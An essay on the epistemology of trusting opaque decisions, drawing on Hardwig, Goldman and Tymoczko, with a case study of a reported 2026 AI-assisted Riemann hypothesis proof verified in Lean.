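# Whether a decision can be known to be correct when no human understands why it is correct

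## Knowing that a decision is right and knowing why

People constantly act on judgements that they cannot check for themselves. The usual defence is that somebody else could check them, because the doctor or engineer understands the reasons even if the patient or passenger does not. That defence is harder to make for some computer programs, which now outperform every human at a task but reach their answers in ways that nobody, including their designers, can follow. People who have to act on such an answer need to decide whether anyone can know that it is correct, and on what grounds, which is also a question in epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

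An example from arithmetic separates several things that the question treats as one. The number 8051 is the product of two primes. Someone can find them by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on; the first twenty-two primes fail, and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone can then check the result with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, without knowing how the factors were found. They could have come from the twenty-three divisions, from noticing that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or from a guess.

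A decision is *correct* if it meets the standard that applies to it. An arithmetic answer has to be true, a chess move has to win the game, a treatment has to help the patient, and a judge's sentence has to follow the law. *Verification* means establishing that an answer is correct, with or without grasping why. *Understanding* means grasping the reasons that make it correct, well enough to explain them and apply them to new cases. Someone who factors 8051 by noticing that it is 90² − 7² can factor 9991, which is 100² − 3², in the same way. Someone who multiplies 83 × 97 on a calculator and gets 8051 has verified the factorization without learning a method that would help with 9991.

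The claim that 8051 is not prime is easy to verify because the pair 83 and 97 is a *certificate* for it. A certificate is something supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. Other claims are harder to verify. The obvious way to confirm that 8053 is prime is to divide it by all twenty-four primes up to 89 and find that none divides it evenly. (Number theorists do have certificates of primality, but checking one takes more than a single multiplication.) Certificates are scarce outside mathematics. A doctor, for example, cannot attach anything to a diagnosis that would let the patient confirm it by a mechanical routine.

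Without a certificate, people tend to rely on a *track record*, the known rate at which a source has been right on a stated kind of question. Compiling one requires *ground truth*, meaning right answers known independently of the source. If a calculator has passed ten thousand test sums, people have reason to believe its next answer. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, would say that no further justification is needed. But unlike a certificate, which is evidence about a particular answer, a track record is evidence about the source, and only for questions like the ones on which people have tested it.

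### Steps that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who worked on computer simulation, supplied the usual term for processes of this sort. In 2004 he called many simulations *epistemically opaque* because nobody can directly inspect and check most of the steps between start and finish (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Under his fuller 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a particular person if that person does not know everything relevant to it, though they may be able to learn it. It is *essentially* opaque to a person X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" all the elements that bear on the result (cited in Koskinen, 2023, *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*).

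Most drivers do not understand how a car engine works, but they could learn by taking a course in mechanics. A large neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, which a training procedure adjusts and no programmer chooses. It is opaque even to its developers, and no course could change that, because no human could trace the computation in any reasonable time.

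Opacity also has more ordinary causes. Doboszewski and Elder mention technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy, which lessons or a court order could remove. They also cite a looser sense of the word, from the philosopher Eric Winsberg's work on climate models: the people who build a model may be unable to say why it gets some features of the climate right and others wrong. That can happen to someone who has read every line of the code. Seeing all the steps is therefore no guarantee of understanding. (At best it explains how an answer came about, and a justification, which shows the answer to be right, is a different thing.)

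### Ninety-nine physicists and one measurement

The problem is older than AI. In 1983, *Physical Review Letters* published "Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV", a three-and-a-half-page report with 99 authors. The experimenters had fired a beam of photons into a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator and looked for the tracks of short-lived "charmed" particles. The philosopher John Hardwig asked co-author William Bugg how such work gets done and reported Bugg's account in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985).

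The experiment belonged to a series costing perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis. They went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group, with about a third of the data, spent 60 person-years on its share. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not even know how a given number in the article was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have carried out the revisions of theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Even for someone with the lifespan and ability to do it all alone, repeating the experiment would not have made sense, because Bugg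 expected a better technique to supersede the measurement within three years.

Hardwig builds a general account of *deference* on cases like this. To defer is to accept a judgement because of whose it is, without having checked the reasons. Suppose A is an expert with evidence for a proposition and B is a layperson with none. B may still have good reason to think that A has done the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig claims that this gives B a good reason to believe the proposition, though a peculiar one, because it is not evidence for the proposition itself. The case for the proposition gets no stronger when B hears that A has evidence. If people form a chain in which each relies on the next, the chain can support their belief only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

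He thinks that B's belief is rational even if B could never have made the inquiry, cannot judge how good it was, and would not understand A's reasons if told them. He argues for this by ruling out the alternative, that only first-hand evidence makes a belief rational. On that view, the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become, because each could check a smaller share of its discoveries.

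Hardwig also says that a layperson who insists on thinking independently will often be *less* rational for it. B can put an objection to A, but only people with A's training can tell whether the objection is any good. There are exceptions. B may have grounds to think that A is lying, or has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgement if possible. (How far this duty to defer extends when the source is better than every human is a harder matter.)

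Knowledge is harder to account for than rational belief. Suppose A knows one thing and B another, C and D draw conclusions by relying on them, and E relies on D. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence for the final result. Hardwig sees two ways to maintain that the result is still known. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what he or she knows. The other is that the group is the knower, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". He suspects that readers will find the second easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that knowing requires understanding and evidence. The remaining option, which he does not defend, is to deny that cooperative science yields knowledge at all.

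The physicists can be said to know their result as a group because the relevant expertise was spread among them. Somebody understood the cameras and somebody else understood the statistical cuts, so the collaboration as a whole could answer for the measurement. If a step in the middle of the chain is an essentially opaque program, no subset of the group understands that step, and adding more members does not help. Koskinen records that Humphreys had noticed the resemblance between a large collaboration and an opaque simulation, and had added that the opacity has a different source in each. For an opaque program, then, Hardwig's dilemma no longer includes the option that the group knows, unless the program itself counts as one of the knowers. Without that option, either someone can know the program's answer without understanding it or nobody knows it. Only evidence about the program can take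 the place of the person at the end of the chain who has the evidence.

### Evidence about the source

Alvin Goldman thought that Hardwig had made the layperson's trust look blinder than it need be. In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, he points out that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of another kind, for thinking that this expert's reasons are better than a rival's. He lists five places to look for them:

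- the arguments that the experts offer for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to assess them, including degrees and licences;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman had human experts in mind, and the five do not carry over to machines equally well.

Track records carry over best. The puzzle is how a novice can check answers in a field without knowing the right ones. Goldman replies that a novice may be unable to work out an answer at one time, though it becomes plain to everybody later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A novice who knows no astronomy can therefore infer that a forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right has some special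 ability. A program's track record is easier to check than a person's, because its developers can run it on thousands of old cases with recorded outcomes. But checking a track record requires that people can eventually see the right answers, and for some decisions they never can.

Agreement is more treacherous, and Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Suppose that an expert X asserts a hypothesis H. A novice who reasons by Bayes' rule should multiply the odds on H by

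P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the novice should multiply again by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

Suppose each expert asserts H 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, X's assertion makes H 80 per cent likely. If Y reached the same view independently, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94 per cent. If Y instead repeats whatever X says, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. The likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is then 1, and H stays at 80 per cent however many such followers agree. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y only sometimes follows X, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

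Goldman remarks that two people in one field commonly share influences even when neither copies the other. The problem is worse with programs. A second copy of the same program will agree with the first whether or not the first is right, and two programs from different companies may have learned from much the same data, so they may well share mistakes too. A novice can learn little from how many programs agree until somebody has established how independently they reached their answers.

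The same worry applies to credentials, because Goldman treats a licence as a form of agreement, in which examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves regard as the basics of the field. Outside bodies can examine a program too, but then somebody has to judge how good their examinations are.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. With a program, the financial interest belongs to the company that sells it, so evidence of this kind applies to whoever built the program and whoever reported the tests. It also applies to a whole field that has reason to oversell its results, a bias Goldman thinks novices will find much harder to detect.

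That leaves the experts' arguments, which are probably the weakest support a machine can offer. A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises directly, but can notice when one expert has an answer to every point and the other has none. Goldman counts this as a modest sign that the first is the greater expert. He is warier of speed and smoothness, which a good coach can teach. A program that returns only a number gives the novice no argument to assess, and one that writes fluent prose is as quick and smooth when wrong as when right.

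### Whether a program can take the expert's place

*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) proposes that people treat an opaque program much as a layperson treats a specialist. Patients trust doctors because boards certify them and can revoke their licences, even though a doctor's reasoning is as much a black box to patients as any neural network. Ross infers that people who demand transparency from AI want a guarantee that it is trustworthy, and that there may be other ways to provide one. One objection is that human experts presumably also care about doing good, while programs do not. Ross replies that deference to experts has always rested fundamentally on what expertise is and on the institutions that vouch for it, rather than on faith in the experts' goodness.

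Ross limits this permission by adapting Hardwig's conditions on the layperson. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross allows an opaque program only if neither humans nor transparent programs have done the task on that scale, no transparent program practically could, and nobody can explain the opaque program satisfactorily in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh both the harm of failing at the task and the harm of leaving it undone. Ross grants that many opaque programs already in use may not meet these conditions.

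Ross acknowledges that certification is the difficulty. The boards that license doctors earned their standing over a long history, whereas AI has a "short and checkered past". Ross tentatively suggests counting training epochs (passes through the training data) instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because epochs measure how long training lasted, while a medical board's standing depends on how patients fare under the doctors it licenses. A better suggestion is to build several programs for the same task, with different designs and separate training data, and see whether they converge. This turns Goldman's independence condition into an engineering requirement. Ross thinks it unclear whether enough sufficiently varied programs exist for any such task.

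Koskinen criticizes a different part of the same analogy, without discussing Ross. According to Koskinen, philosophers of science largely agree that joint research depends on trust and that trust is more than reliance. A rope that snaps disappoints the climber who relied on it, but a colleague can betray a scientist's trust and has to answer for it. Relying on an instrument also involves trusting the people behind it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, and a biologist who could not explain a microscope trusts somebody who could. Koskinen argues that an essentially opaque program has no such person behind it. The way it sorts data may involve value judgments, such as which kind of mistake is worse, and nobody can take informed responsibility for judgments that nobody can inspect.

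Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small round patch of psychedelic colours. Placing the patch in a scene led image classifiers to label the picture a toaster, regardless of the lighting or what else was in the scene. It is not entirely clear why this works. Koskinen accepts that testing can give scientists good grounds to rely on opaque programs, and that scientists do proceed this way. But Koskinen objects that tests justify only reliance, while the best available account of why anyone should believe collaborative science requires trust.

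In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), Uwe Peters argues that people can take responsibility for an instrument without knowing everything relevant about how it works inside. They need to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and gives reliable results. Parents, for example, answer for the damage their three-year-old son causes even though they do not fully grasp why he acts as he does. Scientists do not fully grasp their own minds either, so if responsibility required such knowledge, none of them could take responsibility for their own conclusions, which Peters considers absurd. He thinks a scientist's trustworthiness depends on methodological training, reporting rules and attempts to reproduce the results, rather than on what is in the scientist's head. Developers can subject a program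 to comparable checks. He adds that a doctrine on which nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque program would be very convenient for the companies that make them.

The example of the child doesn't establish as much as Peters needs. Parents who pay for a window their son broke are liable for it, but nobody concludes from this that what he *says* is true. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a 2024 response, which Peters (2024) quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen wrote that developers may well be morally and legally responsible for a tool while being unable to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. That would require them to explain on request the criteria behind its individual classifications.

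Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. To support the diagnosis, she points to amyloid plaques in one region, mentions that she trained on thousands of such scans, and says that she has been highly accurate so far. Software can in principle provide the same kinds of support for an opaque program by highlighting a region of the scan, describing the program's training, and reporting its accuracy. Developers can then test the highlighting by masking the region and seeing whether the program's performance drops. Neither the radiologist's explanation nor the software's output can prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Peters concludes that trust comes in degrees, and that science that uses opaque AI can earn enough of it, though perhaps less than science done by humans alone.

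This reply to the demand for full transparency seems sound. But of the radiologist's three reasons, only the plaques concern this patient, and they persuade her colleagues because the colleagues know how plaques relate to Alzheimer's. The other two are a credential and a track record, both on Goldman's list. It is still disputed whether those two would be enough on their own for a program that offers nothing a human expert recognises as a reason. The toaster patch is a ground for caution, because it caused a kind of error that no radiologist has made, and medicine and science have developed their checks over a long time around the ways people go wrong.

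### Two answers

One answer is that people can establish that a decision is correct without understanding why. Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view for the Event Horizon Telescope, the network of radio dishes that produced the first picture of a black hole's shadow. The dishes sample the incoming signal so sparsely that many different images fit the data, and the analysis runs years behind the observations (a picture published in 2024 used data from 2018). Machine learning could shorten the wait. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust an opaque program so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results, and that there is then little need to make the program explainable. Scientists have long trusted instruments on the same basis. They suggest that if this approach works for an object nobody can visit, it should work in easier cases.

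They also report a case where opacity does harm. Astronomers use simulations of hot plasma to interpret observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and the modellers do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail. A machine-learning method that depends on the simulations has the same problem.

The other answer is that somebody always has to understand something. It takes some grasp of multiplication to see why 83 × 97 = 8051 settles the matter. Somebody has to judge that a new case resembles those in the track record, or that two checks are independent, and a further track record can support that judgement only if somebody judges it relevant in turn. Hardwig similarly remarks that a chain of reliance must end with a person who has the evidence. Defenders of the first answer can concede much of this and say that people need to understand the check but not the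 reasons behind the decision. The disagreement is then about whether understanding the check is always enough, which matters little when the check is as good as a multiplication but a great deal when only the people or programs that produced an answer are able to judge it.

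## The 2026 machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One of the hardest results in mathematics can now be checked almost as reliably as a multiplication. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, with no readable paper. The next day the communities behind Lean, the programming language he had used, certified it as correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, yet understood it.

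### The hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians can estimate how many there are below x by integrating 1/ln t up to x. For x = 1,000,000 the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is below 550.

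Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. When s is a complex number with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and it has a unique natural extension to every other s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The link with primes is that each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the error in the estimate, and a zero with real part b adds one of size roughly x^b. A *generalized* hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the 1s on top of the fractions with certain repeating patterns of numbers. They govern, for example, how evenly the primes divide among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

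Few mathematicians doubted any of this, since computers had located trillions of zeros, all on the line. But a pattern in number theory can hold in every case checked and still fail later, so only a proof covers all the cases. For example, the estimate above is too high at every large x for which anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is also too low infinitely often. The first known place where it is too low is near 10^316, far beyond any count.

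### What Alpöge released

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note on his website. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. He modelled his proof on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a zero, repeated many times, at each solution of an equation. The function can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, which limits the number of solutions. The method uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

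Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a substitute, a chain of "theta lifts" (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another). Claude then suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge expected the length of the chain alone to astonish other mathematicians.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components. The hard part is an estimate that uses the theta lifts, among much else, to show that certain sums over primes stay below roughly the square root of x throughout long stretches of numbers. The rest is closer to familiar analysis. A zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict that bound, and the zeta function's symmetry would pair any nontrivial zero with real part below 1/2 with one above it, so all the nontrivial zeros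 have real part exactly 1/2.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported a footnote in which Alpöge said that he was not yet expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out. He had based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many newspapers repeated the figure, but three days later he explained that it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which he wrote that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

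Alpöge's announcement would have scored badly on Goldman's list of reasons to trust or doubt an expert. His employer had just gone public, he admitted that he did not follow parts of his own argument, and he had joked about its length. None of this turned out to matter much, because nobody had to take his word or Claude's.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean began in 2013 as a project of the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura. In a set of slides, de Moura (2025) describes it as a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that people can write mathematical arguments in it and have a computer check them. Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A complete Lean proof can be as short as three lines:

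```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). The third line is the proof, an instruction to replace a with 2m and b with 2n, then expand the right-hand side using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`, which states that k(m + n) = km + kn. Both sides are then 2m + 2n, which completes the proof.

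Lean handles this in two stages. A large program called the elaborator expands the short instruction into a full logical derivation. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step in the derivation follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and that the conclusion is exactly the statement in the first two lines. If someone changed m + n to m × n in the statement, the elaborator would be unable to expand the instruction and would report an error. If a bug made the elaborator produce an invalid derivation, the kernel would reject it.

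Because of this division of labour, a proof's author does not have to be trustworthy. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can establish that a company's accounts balance without knowing the company's business. The kernel does the same kind of checking on Alpöge's files as on the three lines above, but far more of it.

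### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

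Only a person can answer the question about the statement, because the kernel has no access to what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". Alpöge had not written the formal statement himself. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that formalized the theory around it. It is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
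  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean have to return a value everywhere, so Mathlib uses a placeholder there. The condition that s is not 1 keeps this placeholder out of the hypothesis. A reader has to know this to see that the condition is harmless.

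Someone also has to check that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. If the name stood for a function that always equals 1, the statement would be true simply because that function has no zeros. Loeffler and Stoll's project gives some confidence in the definition, because it used the same body of theory to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

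Compilation was the easiest thing to confirm. The release has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and HeadTopics reports that Sutherland compiled all of them without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly.

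But a program can compile without proving what its author says it proves. The code might change a key definition, so that a theorem with the right name has the wrong content. It might also assume something it should prove, and Lean's `sorry` command lets authors leave a gap to fill later. To rule out altered definitions, checkers used two independent tools to compare the theorem in the code with Mathlib's original statement, and both found a match. To rule out hidden assumptions, they listed every axiom on which the main theorems depend. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms (the axiom of choice and two technical rules about equality), and any unfinished step would have appeared on it.

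Buzzard asks about bugs because Lean's kernel has had some. A kernel that could be made to accept 0 = 1 would accept a proof of anything. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, which describes two precautions. Checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, also checked the proof. In Sutherland's tests, the checker nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on computing steps in five of the files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

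Agreement between kernels is evidence only to the extent that the kernels are independent, as Goldman showed for human experts. Kernels written by different people are unlikely to share a programming mistake, but they all implement the same logical rules, so none of them would catch a contradiction in those rules. Con-leche and a further checker, con-ron, partly address this worry because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so such a guarantee has to assume something beyond the rules themselves. This doubt concerns the foundations of mathematics in general and applies to handwritten proofs too.

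On 21 November the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed their statement. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". The communities' statement certifies the original hypothesis, and the checks on the main theorems also cover the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions.

The checkers did have to understand something, which fits the view that somebody always must. They had to read a short definition and know enough number theory to recognise it. They also had to understand what the comparison tools compare, and judge that the kernels were independent enough. But nobody had to know what a theta lift is. Most people will take Sutherland's word for the result, but that trust ultimately rests on a computation that anybody with a large enough computer can repeat.

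### The four colour theorem and "Simon says"

Philosophers had argued about a case like this half a century earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 local patterns. If any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would contain at least one of these patterns. But none of the patterns can occur in that smallest map, so no map needs a fifth colour. They showed by hand, over hundreds of pages, that the list was complete. A computer took about 1,200 hours to rule out the patterns, and no human could repeat that work.

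Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", arguing that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can follow it from beginning to end. One step in the Appel–Haken argument depends entirely on a computer's report. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the four-color theorem have changed what they mean by a proof, and that their belief now rests partly on something like a laboratory experiment.

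Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon proves many theorems that his colleagues can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to follow, and they trust him so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same logical form. Mathematicians on Earth may have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have about Simon, but it is still evidence about the source rather than the proof.

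Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking one. People want proofs to be surveyable, he argued, because otherwise they can't tell whether the proofs are correct. If they have another way to tell, an argument that no one can survey is still a proof. This seems right as far as correctness goes, and it fits what mathematicians do when they can't fully check a proof themselves. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were "99%" certain. Hales then organised a formal, machine-checked proof, which took from 2003 to 2014.

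Alpöge's proof is much less surveyable than Appel and Haken's 1976 proof, whose overall plan people could at least follow. But it fits the story of Simon less well, because nobody accepts "Claude says" as a step. Claude had to supply every step, and a small program independent of Claude checked them. Tymoczko's remaining point is that the proof relies on the premise that the computers worked as intended. That premise is empirical, but so is the premise that a referee read a 900-page proof attentively throughout.

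On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models. Mathematicians were almost sure that Alpöge's proof worked, although they could not read it, but were unsure about Masullo's, which they could read.

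### Certainty and digestion

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that such an object is a proof in the sense that matters. De Toffoli argued in 2021, in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, that justification in mathematics depends on arguments that people with the right training can share and check. On that view, the 17 million lines lack only readers who can follow them. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that the result is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of helicopter engineering but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

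In Cheng's comparison, the helicopter does reach the summit. If the question is only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the method used to reach the answer does not matter. De Toffoli and Duede's position also allows people to know that the hypothesis is true, provided that someone can know a mathematical fact without having a proof in their sense. Most people know the Pythagorean theorem that way. The Riemann hypothesis was unusual in November 2026 because no one had such a proof of it.

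Other mathematicians separate the question of whether the proof is correct from the question of whether anyone understands it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" and that no human understood it yet. Terence Tao of UCLA, in a post that Torres summarises, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. The other two were a human-readable claimed proof about the Euler equations for idealised fluids and a readable but incomplete argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids. A result can be certain however little it has been digested.

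In slides from 2026, de Moura describes asking an AI coding tool to prove that there are infinitely many primes, giving it only a definition and the statement, without Mathlib. The tool succeeded, and anyone can replay the proof without AI. He concludes that people need to be able to *read* formal mathematics, even if machines do most of the writing.

Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, but certainty is useful even without understanding, partly because it removes an assumption from other results. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but a verdict of "prime" was guaranteed only if the generalized hypothesis held. With a later refinement by Eric Bach, the test needs just under a million quick calculations for a 300-digit number, where trial division would need around 10^147 divisions. (Other good tests do not depend on the hypothesis.) Many theorems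 were conditional in the same way. Those that assumed only the version for Dirichlet L-functions are now unconditional, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

The certificate does much less to provide what mathematicians most wanted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls Tao telling an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize problems like this partly because solving them seems to require new mathematics, or a connection nobody has noticed. Confirming that the hypothesis is true provides neither. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he too noted that nobody fully understood it.

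### When the proof comes with a paper

OpenAI's experience suggests that Alpöge could not have avoided all this by asking Claude to write the argument out in English. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced that its AI agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another great open question, by showing that a fluid under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the same day.) OpenAI supplied both a Lean proof and a 166-page paper, but mathematicians found the paper hard to learn from.

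A more serious problem emerged in October, when Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres describes, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that they did not correspond. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may repair a mistake or use a different argument, and Lean's kernel will accept the result if the new argument works. The theorem is then certain, but because the kernel checked only the Lean proof, it may have established nothing about the written one.

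A proof's length is a poor measure of how hard the argument has to be. People have reportedly condensed another OpenAI result from 49 pages to half a page. AI systems have little reason to look for a short proof when a long one passes the same check, and rewards for speed also discourage authors from looking for one. According to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that explains it, and Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

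Such work is also growing faster than anyone can examine it. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most from a single prompt. When Buzzard published his questions in November, he noted that for many of these results nobody had yet checked whether the code proves the stated theorem or whether it exploits a kernel bug. These checks take far less work than refereeing, but someone still has to run them and read each formal statement, and far fewer people will volunteer to do so for an obscure theorem than for the Riemann hypothesis.

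### Learning the proof afterwards

Work on understanding Alpöge's proof began at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. Both prove the same main theorems. Formal proofs can be shortened in this way because a computer can confirm after each cut that the argument still holds. An editor who shortened a conventional proof that nobody understood could not tell whether the cuts had ruined it.

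Explanations for people have come more slowly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from three AI systems, wrote an account of the ideas. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his fifteen-step outline of the argument, along with two much longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems wrote much of both reconstructions, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. Because only the theorem is certified, these reconstructions, like OpenAI's paper, could be plausible and still differ from the real argument in places where no reader would notice.

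In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a paper of 2 December, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on a certain sum over primes. Holtz states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic estimate on which that bound depends. The illustrated guide to the proof has a similar gap. Its author checked the closing deductions assuming the hard estimate, but checked only some parts of the estimate itself. So far, people best understand the part of the proof that most resembles mathematics they already knew.

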